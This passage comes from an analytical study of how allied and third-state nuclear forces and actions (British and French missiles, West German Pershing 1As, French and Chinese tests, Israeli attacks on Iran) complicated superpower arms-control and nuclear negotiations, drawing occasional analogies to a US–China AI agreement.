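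By the tests set out above, the concern was more than a pretext. Soviet leaders pressed it in private, where they had no public to impress, and their main opponent thought it reasonable. But the Soviets dropped it within a month, once they had a total they could accept. The two countries signed SALT II in June 1979. The US Senate never voted on it, and by January 1980 the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had ended its chances of ratification.

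In a private talk on 26 October 1974, recorded in the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1974), Brezhnev also proposed to Kissinger that the two powers jointly retaliate against any third state that used nuclear weapons against either of them or their allies. "Our allies do not have nuclear weapons, though yours do," he pointed out. Kissinger promised that no foreign government would hear of the offer. In his briefing for Ford, he described such approaches as aimed in practice at China and as having overtones of "condominium", which some allies feared.

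### SS-20s against British and French missiles

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to replace its older missiles aimed at Europe with the SS-20, a mobile missile with a range of about 5,000 kilometres and three warheads that could each hit a separate target. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 new American missiles (464 cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles) in Western Europe from late 1983. Meanwhile the United States would negotiate with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), but it refused from the start to include British and French forces in the talks. In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed a "zero" option: the United States would deploy none of the new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own intermediate-range missiles.

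Moscow also wanted no new American missiles, but it meant to keep enough SS-20s to balance Britain and France. According to Zubenko, it first offered to cut its SS-20s from 243 to 178, and in 1982 it lowered the proposed ceiling to 162. Britain and France together had that many missiles. Britain had 64, all on submarines, and France had 80 on submarines and 18 in silos.

The offer would have left the two sides equal in missiles but not in the number of targets they could hit. The 162 SS-20s would have carried 486 warheads, each able to hit a separate target. French missiles then had one warhead each, and the warheads on a British Polaris came down around a single target, so the allied force could hit about 162 targets. This would have given Moscow a three-to-one advantage, and the Soviet Union also had many longer-range missiles that could hit London and Paris.

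President François Mitterrand objected to the forum as well as the number. In a 1983 television interview quoted by Zubenko, he described the "strange spectacle" of two foreign countries bargaining over French submarine missiles in talks that did not cover their own. The British were buying Trident missiles from the United States to replace Polaris and worried that an arms treaty would interrupt the supply. In March 1982 Reagan assured Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher in writing that he was ready to supply the missiles.

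The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on 23 November 1983. The West German parliament had voted the day before to go ahead with deploying American Pershing II missiles, and the first were arriving. British and French forces had not suddenly changed that autumn, so the timing suggests that the American deployments were the immediate cause of the walkout.

Earlier, in July 1982, the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a private compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe, the United States would give up the Pershing II, and Moscow would get no compensation for British and French missiles. Both governments rejected it. Washington did not want to lose the Pershing II, so the allied missiles were not the only obstacle. Moscow's demand to count them still mattered, because it let Moscow present an otherwise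 unequal offer, 162 Soviet missiles against no American ones, as a fair balance.

Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, gave up the demand in stages. That October he proposed separate talks with Britain and France, but his negotiators soon went back to linking the SS-20s to the allied forces. In January 1986 he asked only that the two countries promise not to expand their arsenals. The demand faded after he met Reagan at Reykjavik in October.

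Gorbachev revealed his reasons in a remark to his defence minister, Marshal Sergei Sokolov, at a Politburo discussion in February 1987. "There will be no war with Britain or France," he said, and he thought that removing the medium-range missiles would not change that. Britain had ordered Trident and France was fitting its submarines with better missiles, so the allied forces had not become weaker. But Gorbachev had changed his estimate of what these countries might do. In the earlier example, this would mean that B had lowered its weight for C almost to zero.

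A treaty followed within the year, but removing this obstacle may not have been the main reason. Two days after that discussion, Gorbachev also stopped insisting that the dispute over missile defence be settled in the same package. He had removed two obstacles in a few months, and nobody can say which mattered more. He was also willing to give up far more missiles than the Americans were, which suggests that he wanted the treaty for wider reasons.

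### The West German Pershing 1A

West Germany's missiles then became a problem. Its air force had 72 Pershing 1As, an older type with a range of about 740 kilometres. They had mattered little while the talks concentrated on longer-range weapons. In the spring of 1987 the two powers moved towards eliminating all their ground-launched missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres, and Soviet negotiators demanded that the Pershing 1As be included.

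Zubenko describes these missiles as American-controlled, but that was true only of their warheads. West Germany owned the missiles, while American soldiers guarded the nuclear warheads. The arrangement differed from those of the other two allies:

| Force | Missile | Warhead | Whose consent a launch required |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Polaris | American-built, British-owned | British | The British prime minister |
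| French missiles | French | French | The French president |
| West German Pershing 1A | American-built, West German-owned | American | The American and West German governments |

The United States argued that West Germany's 72 missiles belonged to a third country, so talks between two governments could not dispose of them. The Soviet Union argued that the talks should cover them because their warheads were American, like the others under discussion. The Soviet case had some legal force. West Germany had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons and could hardly have a nuclear force of its own, which made it hard to argue that the weapons were not American.

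The American position protected other programmes of cooperation with allies as well as the 72 old missiles. If a US–Soviet treaty could restrict one such programme, it could restrict others, and Zubenko reports that Britain feared this precedent. The same kind of split could arise in AI, though this is an inference. A data centre in Japan might train a Japanese company's model on American chips, and whether the data centre counted as American would depend on whether the test was the chips, the model or the owner.

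On 26 August 1987 the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, announced that his country would not modernise the missiles and would eventually dismantle them, on certain conditions. An American statement of the same day, kept by the Reagan Library (1987), lists the conditions as Washington understood them:

- The United States and the Soviet Union had to agree to eliminate their INF missiles worldwide.
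- They had to settle the remaining questions of verification to the satisfaction of "all concerned", which would include the countries where inspectors were to work.
- They had to ratify the treaty and bring it into force.
- They had to actually destroy their missiles on the agreed timetable.

Under these terms, West Germany would act last. Moscow would have to destroy its own missiles over three years and trust that whoever then governed in Bonn would keep Kohl's promise. In return, Moscow would see the Pershing 1As removed without having to win the argument about who owned them. The Americans could keep insisting that the Pershing 1As "have not been and will not be" a subject of their talks with Moscow.

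Kohl could not dispose of the warheads, because they belonged to the United States. By the time Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December, their negotiators had agreed that once West Germany gave up the missiles, the United States would take back the warheads and eliminate their re-entry vehicles, the outer bodies that protect a warhead as it falls, under the same procedures as for its own missiles. The treaty's protocol provides for this without naming West Germany, referring only to re-entry vehicles released from existing programmes of cooperation. The nuclear explosives did not have to be destroyed, because the treaty let both powers remove them from all the missiles they scrapped. West Germany dismantled its Pershing 1As in 1991, as the two powers finished destroying their own missiles.

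Kohl's decision may not have been unilateral. The White House said that the future of the missiles was for West Germany to decide, in consultation with NATO, though it had good reason to present the decision as Kohl's alone. It also had a list of his conditions ready on the day he spoke, so the two governments had clearly been in touch. But Kohl had his own motives. Many West Germans opposed nuclear weapons, and his coalition was divided. His foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, wanted to give up the missiles, while conservatives in Kohl's own camp did not. Most likely, Kohl made a choice that Washington welcomed and had probably hoped for.

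It is harder to judge how much the treaty depended on Kohl's decision. The two powers went on to destroy 2,692 missiles under it, and it is hard to believe that Gorbachev would have given that up over 72 old ones. He or the Americans might eventually have yielded, but neither had done so by late August, when Kohl made his announcement. About three weeks later, in mid-September, the two governments declared that they had agreed in principle on a treaty. Kohl had removed an obstacle that neither of them could remove without giving way on allied weapons.

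### New START and the return of the demand

Allied arsenals matter more as the US and Russian ones shrink. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Britain caps its stockpile at 260 warheads, and France had about 290 in 2025. Together that is 550, or 35 per cent of the New START limit. In 2013 President Barack Obama proposed cutting that limit by up to a third, to about 1,030, and 550 is 53 per cent of that. The comparison is rough, because the allied numbers include warheads in storage, but it shows why an issue worth at most 200 launchers in 1974 might look larger to Russia now.

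Zubenko found that the British and French arsenals did not come up in the New START negotiations. Russia raised them in response to Obama's proposal, and more insistently after the United States and Russia had reached the treaty's limits in 2018. On 21 February 2023, nearly a year into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though his government promised to stay within its numerical limits. He accused the West of seeking Russia's strategic defeat and of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. He added that Russia would have to know how the British and French arsenals would be taken into account before it could return to the treaty.

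The timing makes it unlikely that the British and French arsenals caused Russia's suspension of New START. Britain announced in March 2021 that it would raise its warhead ceiling to 260, after earlier plans to cut it to 180. Russia had agreed to extend the treaty only weeks before, and it stayed in for almost two years after the announcement. It blocked the return of American inspectors in August 2022, when relations were already collapsing over Ukraine. The war is enough to explain the suspension. No private Russian records are available to test this reading, whereas Kissinger's papers are available for 1974.

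In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same and took no steps to upset the balance. He did not require limits on British or French weapons. Moscow could therefore set aside its demand to count those weapons when it wanted to, as it had at Vladivostok. In 2023 the demand served mainly as a pretext, or at least as a condition for returning to the treaty. Moscow may well be sincere, however, when it raises British and French weapons as an objection to much deeper cuts.

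The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. Britain and France had meanwhile given Moscow more reason to object to their nuclear forces. France is preparing its air base at Luxeuil for 40 Rafale aircraft and, by 2035, a hypersonic nuclear missile, according to Zubenko. It has also offered to give its deterrent a wider European role. In June 2025 Britain decided to buy 12 F-35A aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs. As with the Pershing 1A, the ally would own the delivery system and the United States the warhead. A month later London and Paris declared that their nuclear forces, while independent, could be coordinated, which makes it easier for Russia to argue that it faces a single Western arsenal.

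According to Zubenko's October 2025 account of the Russian position, further US and Russian cuts would weaken Russia's deterrent unless Britain and France also took part. Britain and France do not want limits on their strategic forces, but they are interested in measures to reduce the risk of war. The United States is more concerned about China, whose arsenal the Pentagon has projected could reach 1,500 warheads by 2035. It now wants China counted, but Russia says it cannot bring China in, and the United States says the same about Britain and France.

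## French and Chinese nuclear tests during the test-ban talks

A test ban requires an ally to give up a weapon it has not yet built, whereas Britain and France already had missile submarines when Moscow asked to count them in SALT I. In 1958 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had exploded nuclear weapons, and that autumn they began to negotiate a treaty to end all such tests. The three would keep what they had learned from their own tests. France, an American ally, and China, a Soviet ally since 1950, could hardly build a reliable bomb without testing, so the treaty would have kept them permanently behind, and both went ahead with testing.

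### A pause that did not bind France

In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once talks began, and Britain did the same. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. The Soviet Union exploded two more devices in the first days of November, claiming a right to match the Western tests held since March. Eisenhower declared that this freed the United States from its promise, but he continued the pause "for the time being". *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history that draws on the conference records and interviews with American participants, reports no public evidence that any of the three governments then tested until September 1961. The pause rested on separate declarations, without a treaty or inspectors.

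These declarations left France's position unclear. In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to test unless "the Western Powers" resumed, according to *Atom Tests*, in New Zealand's online newspaper archive Papers Past. France was a Western power but had never tested, so it had nothing to resume. French officials replied the next day that France remained free to prepare its bomb until the Geneva talks produced an agreement, according to *French Bomb* (1959), in the Press, a New Zealand newspaper. By July 1961 France's conditions had become stricter. The foreign minister, Couve de Murville (1961), told his ambassador in Washington that France could not consider stopping its tests without decisive steps to convert existing nuclear stocks to peaceful uses.

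The Soviet draft treaty, presented on the first day in Geneva, had a single sentence on other states, which said that the three governments would "promote" the same undertaking by all of them. Jacobson and Stein take this to mean that each government would have had some duty to see that its allies did not test, which at the time meant France and China, though the draft set no penalty for failing to do so.

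Washington did not want to confront France in public. When the UN General Assembly asked France in late 1959 to cancel its first test, the United States voted against the resolution. Eisenhower's staff expected a reporter to ask whether he would now use his influence in Paris. In *Briefing Paper for President's Press Conference* (1959), they drafted a reply saying that the United States could best serve the UN's wishes by working for success in the Geneva talks. A year later, the French attitude led the United States to abstain on an Irish resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons.

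France exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960 near Reggane, in the Algerian Sahara, and some of the fallout reached Nigeria, according to *Britain’s Safety Arguments*. It tested again in April 1960, on 27 December 1960 and on 25 April 1961. The fourth explosion completed its atmospheric tests in the Sahara.

### The Soviet warnings

The first French test did not stop the talks. Five weeks later, in March 1960, the Soviet delegation moved a long way towards an American proposal for a treaty that would exempt small underground explosions, on condition that the three governments also paused those explosions. That July the chief Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, threatened to resume testing, but a report in Papers Past shows that he was objecting to underground research explosions planned by the United States.

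On 21 March 1961, when President John F. Kennedy's new administration brought a set of concessions to Geneva, the Soviet delegate raised the French tests. He said they looked like a "division of labour" among allies, in which France could do "definite work" on improving nuclear weapons for the United States and Britain while the Soviet Union kept its word. In the same speech he demanded that the inspection system be run by a three-member body instead of a single administrator, with one member from each bloc and one from the neutral states. The West called this the "troika" and rejected it as a Soviet veto over inspections.

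Jacobson and Stein consider the insinuation about France plainly false. The French devices were too simple to interest American or British designers, and Soviet monitoring stations must have shown this. In the earlier example's terms, such a crude bomb was evidence that A was not using C to get round the agreement. But Jacobson and Stein also find a reasonable worry behind the charge. Later French devices might be harder to tell from American ones, and a French bomb would strengthen NATO even if France shared nothing. It may also have increased China's desire for a bomb of its own.

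The Soviet response to the fourth French test was uneven. *A-Test by France*, in Papers Past, reported that Moscow Radio called it "a blow to efforts to reach agreement", but that Tsarapkin did not mention it in Geneva. Three weeks later, on 15 May, he threatened that the Soviet Union would walk out of the talks and resume testing if France or any other Western power tested again. *Test Ban Talks* (1961), in the Press, reported that both Western delegates denied helping France or receiving its results. At the Vienna summit in early June, however, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told Kennedy that the Soviet Union would not test until the United States did. In Jacobson and Stein's account, he made no exception for France.

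France did not test again that summer, but on 31 August, Moscow time, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing. It named the French tests and West German rearmament among its reasons, and Time quoted its conclusion about NATO: "This aggressive bloc leaves the Soviet Union no other choice." The government also asked how the West would have reacted if Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally, had begun testing during the pause. The National Guardian (1961), an American weekly sympathetic to Moscow, thought this was a good point, and it was right, because few people in Washington would have accepted a series of Czechoslovak tests as Czechoslovakia's own affair.

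### How far France explains the collapse

American intelligence agencies explained the Soviet decision to resume testing a week later, on 7 September, in the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961). They thought the Soviet armed forces had growing technical reasons to test. The most urgent was probably developing missile defences, but the forces also wanted very large warheads, small light ones, and designs that used less nuclear material. Khrushchev was also threatening a separate peace treaty with East Germany that would put Western rights in West Berlin at risk, and Western governments had responded with military preparations. The analysts believed his political reason for testing was to frighten those governments into negotiating over Berlin, and they did not mention France.

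Judged by the four questions set out earlier, France was a minor cause at most. The answer on timing is the least clear. Experts whom Jacobson and Stein cite thought the Soviet test series must have taken at least six months to prepare, and more likely a year or longer. Preparations were therefore under way before Tsarapkin's speech in March 1961, though possibly after the first French explosions. But a government can prepare tests without having decided to hold them. The CIA analysts put the decision in late July, when France had not tested for three months and the Berlin crisis was getting worse. They also thought Moscow had been waiting for the United States to test first and take the blame, but by July or August it seemed that the Americans would not test first.

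Khrushchev's own remarks fit this reading. He told Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy, that Soviet scientists and military leaders were urging him to test a 100-megaton bomb. According to Time, he told two visiting British politicians that he had resumed testing to shock the West into negotiations on Germany. He made both remarks to Westerners, and he may have wanted the visitors to pass the message on. The American estimate is also limited evidence. It was a rival's judgement, made within days, and the fact that it doesn't mention France does not prove that nobody in the Kremlin cared about French tests.

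The talks could have failed even without the French tests. The United States wanted up to 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and in May 1961 offered a sliding scale of 12 to 20, while Khrushchev told Kennedy that more than three would be espionage. The two sides also disagreed over the Soviet demand that a troika of Western, Soviet-bloc and neutral administrators run the control system.

Later events suggest that French testing was not the decisive cause of the pause's end. When the Geneva conference resumed in November 1961, Moscow insisted on bringing France into the negotiations, but France stayed out. In February 1962 President Charles de Gaulle wrote to the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that France intended to carry out its own tests, according to the summary of Couve de Murville's *Telegram from Maurice Couve de Murville to Hervé Alphand* (1962). The Soviet Union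 still signed a test ban in 1963, so French testing had not made every agreement impossible. That treaty was narrower than the one under discussion in 1961 because it allowed underground tests, and Moscow might still have refused a complete ban that left France free to test. In August 1961 Moscow used French testing mostly as a pretext, though it had a real concern about it, and the pause would very probably have ended anyway.

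### The bomb that Moscow withheld from China

Two years before Tsarapkin complained about France, Soviet leaders worried that the West would make the same complaint about China. In April 1958 Khrushchev urged the Chinese premier to support a test ban (*Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai*, 1958). At the time, Moscow was helping China build a nuclear industry and had promised it a sample atomic bomb.

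On 20 June 1959 the Soviet Party leadership wrote to Beijing that it would not hand over the bomb or its design data for the time being (*Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee*, 1959, Wilson Center). The Soviet leaders argued that if the West learned of the transfer, it might wreck the Geneva talks, where negotiators had already settled most of the articles of a treaty. They added that once there was a treaty, a Chinese test would be "likely to give Western countries grounds to abrogate the testing accord" and to blame the Soviet Union for destroying it.

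Soviet leaders tried to soften their refusal to give China the design data for a bomb. They said Soviet experts would keep helping China produce nuclear material, which would take at least two more years, and that China would not need the data until then. They also said Soviet nuclear weapons would protect every socialist country in the meantime. Moscow was offering China protection instead of a bomb, much as Washington did with West Germany.

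The letter was secret, which makes it better evidence than a speech, but the Soviets were writing to an ally they did not want to offend and had reason to choose a tactful excuse. *Between Aid and Restriction*, Shen and Xia's study of the Soviet aid programme from 1954 to 1960, based on Chinese archives, attributes the change of mind to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, which unnerved the Soviet leaders. A government that feared being drawn into an ally's war would not want to give that ally a bomb, whatever was happening in Geneva.

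The test-ban talks were probably a real reason for Moscow to withhold the bomb from China in 1959, and a convenient one, but they cannot have been the only reason. The last Soviet nuclear advisers left China by August 1960, while the talks were still going on and the two governments were quarrelling openly. When Moscow broke the testing pause in 1961, it lost much of its diplomatic excuse for withholding the bomb. CIA analysts expected China to renew its request but saw no sign that Moscow had become more willing to help.

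### A treaty with two holdouts

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. France did not sign. China denounced the treaty, and Premier Zhou Enlai proposed that all heads of state meet to discuss banning and destroying all nuclear weapons, according to The National Interest's *The Strange Story of Russia and China's 1960s Nuclear Weapons Break-Up*. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964, about a year after the treaty came into force, as Kimball and Boese note in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*. Shen and Xia conclude that losing Soviet aid was a serious setback for China's programme but came far too late to stop it.

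Kennedy had told Soviet officials that a treaty that did not restrain China would lack value. Yet neither superpower left the treaty when China tested a bomb, partly because both were so far ahead. By 1964 the United States had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union had thousands, while China had tested a single device and had no missile that could reach America. In the earlier example, C would have had less than one unit, against 100 each for A and B.

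The treaty also did not limit the number of the superpowers' weapons, and it let both keep testing new designs underground. A superpower alarmed by China could therefore strengthen its forces without violating the treaty. By analogy, a US–China limit on AI would be more likely to survive a rival model from a third country if it left both governments some permitted way to respond.

If that was not enough, either power could withdraw under Article IV, an exit clause like the later one in SALT I but with three months' notice instead of six. A Chinese bomb might have qualified as the "extraordinary event" needed to withdraw. No signatory used the clause over France or China, so it is hard to say how much it helped, but it meant a signatory did not have to stake its security on the behaviour of states that had refused to join.

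China's test also gave American officials little reason to suspect that the Soviet Union was using China to get around the ban. Soviet leaders had feared this suspicion in 1959. But China had openly rejected the treaty before it came into force, and it was accusing Moscow of betrayal for having withheld nuclear information since 1959.

France and China weakened the treaty's effect by testing in the atmosphere. France resumed atmospheric tests in the Pacific in 1966 and stopped in 1974, while China continued until 1980. *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* records that neither country has signed the treaty.

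### The cost to the Sino-Soviet alliance

By joining the treaty, the Soviet Union sided with the United States, its main enemy, over China, its largest ally. Crawford and Vu (2020), in *Arms Control and Great-Power Politics*, argue that the treaty hastened the break between the Soviet Union and China, and that American officials wanted it to. When Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna in 1961, he appealed to a shared interest in keeping the bomb from China. Khrushchev did not take up the idea, and Kennedy suspected that Chinese pressure held him back. The Americans later offered to restrain West Germany if Moscow would help restrain China.

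By 1963 American officials doubted that Moscow could stop the Chinese nuclear programme, but they thought a test ban could also help divide the two countries. William Foster, head of the American disarmament agency, told the Senate in May that a treaty would "have a divisive effect on Sino-Soviet relations" even if China stayed out. After the signing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff found technical faults in the treaty but thought it would deepen the split.

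Soviet and Chinese Party leaders met in Moscow from 5 to 20 July in a last attempt to settle their differences. Deng Xiaoping accused the Soviet Union of joining the United States to restrict China's nuclear choices. On 14 July, the Soviet Party published a statement that Clemens (1965) quotes in *Moscow and Arms Control*: "The atomic bomb does not adhere to the class principle". This meant that communists and capitalists had a common interest in avoiding nuclear war. After the treaty, Moscow attacked China for refusing to sign and threatened to expel it from the communist movement.

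But the Sino-Soviet alliance was already failing. Moscow had refused to give China the bomb in 1959 and withdrawn its advisers in 1960, and the two parties disagreed about war, revolution and who should lead world communism. Their split also affected the treaty. Crawford and Vu think that Khrushchev held back from signing one in early 1963 because he did not want to be blamed for breaking with China, and that Deng's attack then persuaded him to go ahead. This account is a little too simple, since Khrushchev had already offered a limited ban in a speech in East Berlin on 2 July, three days before the meeting with the Chinese began. Still, he had less to lose by signing once the alliance was beyond saving. The treaty probably sped up a break that would have happened anyway.

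Historians also disagree about American motives. Wang (2020) describes how Gordon Chang presented the test ban as the culmination of Kennedy's long effort to divide the Soviet Union and China, and how later scholars revised that account. The treaty could have hurt the Sino-Soviet alliance whether or not Kennedy intended it to.

The two superpowers had treated their allies differently. Washington had never promised France a bomb, and it shielded France at the UN even though this somewhat hurt its own standing there. Moscow broke its promise to give China a bomb, then signed a treaty aimed partly at keeping China from getting one. China had good reason to see this as abandonment in Snyder's sense, and to want a bomb that did not depend on Soviet goodwill.

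## Israeli attacks and the Iran nuclear negotiations

France and China disturbed the test-ban talks by building bombs. Israel, an American partner, has used force against Iran's nuclear programme, several times while the United States was negotiating with Iran or about to start. Iran is not a great power, so the case cannot show how much damage an ally could do to an agreement between Washington and Beijing. It can help explain how such damage happens, because a government that is attacked by a great power's partner during talks with that power has to decide whether the great power was behind the attack.

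### The killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh

Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, which is under 1 per cent in natural uranium. Most power stations need 3 to 5 per cent and a bomb needs about 90. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep only a small stock, in return for relief from sanctions. Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. Iran largely kept to the limits for another year, then began to exceed them in July 2019.

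*Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020), by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, describes Iran's nuclear programme just before the first attack. In November 2020, Iran was enriching uranium to 4.5 per cent and had twelve times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed. But inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants daily if they asked, and Iran still applied the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit places a government has not declared as nuclear sites. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Accumulation of Enriched Uranium Slows* reports that Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew by 338 kilograms in the latest quarter, down from 533 in the one before. Joe Biden had just won the American presidential election and had promised to return to the deal.

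On 27 November a remote-controlled machine gun, which reportedly used AI to correct its aim, killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh outside Tehran. Israeli leaders believed he led Iran's efforts to build a bomb. Israel did not claim the killing, but an American official and two intelligence officials attributed it to Israel, and a senior Israeli official told The New York Times that the world should be thankful, according to Common Dreams (2021).

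Two days later, 232 of the 246 members present in Iran's parliament voted for an urgent bill on the nuclear programme (Tasnim's *Iranian MPs Discuss Bill on Strategic Action for Lifting of Sanctions* (2020)). It became law on 2 December. The law ordered the government to start enriching uranium to 20 per cent at once, and to restrict inspectors if the sanctions on Iran's oil and banks were still in place after two months. President Hassan Rouhani had already warned Iranians not to "take the bait". He opposed the law as harmful to diplomacy, according to The Iran Primer's *New Iran Law Accelerating Enrichment*.

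Rouhani's government carried out the law anyway. Iran began enriching uranium to 20 per cent on 4 January 2021. On 23 February it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the daily visits. Under a stopgap arrangement, the IAEA's equipment kept recording, but inspectors could not see the recordings (IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021)).

The Trump administration probably had some knowledge of Israel's plan to kill Fakhrizadeh. The Federal's *Minute planning, gizmos, AI* summarises a press account in which the preparations followed meetings in late 2019 and early 2020 between the director of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and Trump, his secretary of state and the head of the CIA. The account does not establish that the administration approved the plan.

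The same account reports that Israel had wanted to kill Fakhrizadeh since at least 2007, long before the nuclear deal. But the American election may have affected the timing. SOFREP, a military news site, reports that Israeli officials were worried that Biden would win and return to the deal. The killing may therefore have suited the Trump administration while making things harder for the incoming Biden administration. Biden could neither approve nor forbid the killing, so it was unilateral with respect to him, but it may not have been with respect to Trump.

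### Natanz and the move to 60 per cent

On 11 April 2021, days after American and Iranian diplomats began indirect talks in Vienna on restoring the deal, an attack cut power to the underground enrichment hall at Natanz. It damaged about half of the working cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium, and reduced output by more than half (Institute for Science and International Security (2021)). Iran blamed Israel, which did not officially claim this attack either. The White House denied any American involvement, but it could have known about the operation without taking part.

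On 13 April Iran told the IAEA that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, and it started four days later. Uranium at that level has already had most of the enrichment needed for bomb material. The decision went beyond the December law, which had set a target of 20 per cent, and its timing is hard to explain without the sabotage.

Negotiators kept meeting in Vienna into 2022 but never restored the deal. The December law may have done the talks more lasting harm than the sabotage. It required more enrichment and fewer inspections, which narrowed what any Iranian government could offer. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was still defending the law in July 2024, according to JURIST's *Iran supreme leader defends law stalling nuclear talks* (2024). In Putnam's terms, the killing had helped Iranian opponents of the deal shrink their own country's win-set.

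### The strikes of June 2025

In April 2025 Trump's second administration opened new talks with Iran, with Oman as the main mediator. Trump had set a 60-day deadline. In late May he said an agreement was close, but Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was less sure. The two sides planned a sixth round in Oman for 15 June.

On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its duties to inspectors. The same day Iran told the agency that it would set up another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and the agency arranged to inspect it on 13 June. Israel began bombing that day, so the inspectors never went. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) shows that inspectors had been inside the enrichment plant at Fordow on 10 June and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June, just days before the attack.

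Israel acknowledged this attack. Its intelligence officials later told ProPublica that about 70 commandos inside Iran had fired on air defences and missile launchers in the first hours. Iran called off the round of talks in Oman. On 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and the fighting stopped two days later. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA.

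American officials gave changing accounts of the US role in the attack. On the first night, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it "unilateral action" by Israel and said the United States was not involved. Trump then said he had known about the plans, and in November he claimed to have been "very much in charge" of the attack. He may have been exaggerating, since by then he regarded the operation as a success. But he had at least known about the attack, had not stopped it, and had joined it nine days after it began.

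Diplomacy seemed to recover for a while. On 9 September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. But Iran took no steps to carry out the agreement and ended it on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution against Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

### A joint war and a stalled settlement

American and Iranian negotiators met indirectly in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, attended and advised them on verification. Two days after the second meeting, the United States and Israel attacked Iran together (IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026)). The opening strikes killed Khamenei. Israel may have helped persuade Trump to attack, but this was not a unilateral move by an ally, because the United States took part.

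The ceasefire that Pakistan arranged on 8 April is a better example. Within hours, Israel hit Lebanon, where it was fighting the Iran-allied armed group Hezbollah, with its heaviest raids of the war. Pakistan's prime minister said the ceasefire covered Lebanon. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said it did not, and Trump backed him. Iranian media reported that Iran had responded by stopping ships from passing through the Strait of Hormuz. The United States and Iran had agreed to stop fighting without settling whether Israel could keep attacking Lebanon.

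The United States and Iran tried to close this gap in June with a memorandum on ending the war "on all fronts". It gave them 60 days, until 17 August, to agree on the nuclear programme and sanctions, but they did not reach an agreement. Israel did not cause the return to fighting on 8 July, which followed Iranian attacks on merchant ships in the strait.

The two countries were still exchanging strikes in early December, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Vice President JD Vance had proposed direct talks in the autumn, but on 12 November Trump told him to focus on domestic issues and said the United States did not need a deal (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026).

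### Suspected complicity

Iranian officials had grounds to suspect Washington before any of these attacks. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft (2020), published a few weeks after Fakhrizadeh's death, argued that two earlier killings made American participation in his killing easy to believe. The American press had reported that the CIA helped Mossad kill a Hezbollah commander, Imad Mughniyah, and the United States had killed an Iranian general, Qassem Suleimani, in January 2020. These cases do not prove that the United States helped kill Fakhrizadeh, but Iranian officials had to judge his killing with the same history in mind.

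The attacks were not equally Israel's own, as far as the public record shows:

| Attack | Israel's position | Washington's part |
|---|---|---|
| Killing of Fakhrizadeh, November 2020 | Not claimed; officials attributed it to Israel | Probably knew of the planning; approval unproven |
| Natanz, April 2021 | Not officially claimed; Iran blamed Israel | Denied involvement |
| Strikes from 13 June 2025 | Acknowledged | Knew beforehand; joined on 22 June |
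| War from 28 February 2026 | Acknowledged | Attacked jointly |

The American denial over Natanz may have been true. But in June 2025 Washington again denied taking part, and within ten days American aircraft bombed Fordow. An Iranian official looking back would have less reason to believe the first denial and, as in the belief model described earlier, would start from a higher level of suspicion the next time. By analogy, a misleading American message over the US–China incident channel would make China less likely to believe later American messages, including honest ones.

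Even if Iran's leaders had believed Rubio completely, they would still have had reason to doubt the value of a deal. They wanted safety from attack, among other things, and the United States could not promise that if it could not restrain Israel. An investigation that cleared the United States of approving the strikes would have removed the worry that it was negotiating in bad faith, but not the worry that it could not prevent another Israeli attack.

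In December 2026, Araghchi said that Iran did not trust the United States, and that Washington could either meet seven Iranian demands or take confidence-building measures that would allow technical talks about them (Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026)). He was asking for action because he now gave American assurances almost no weight.

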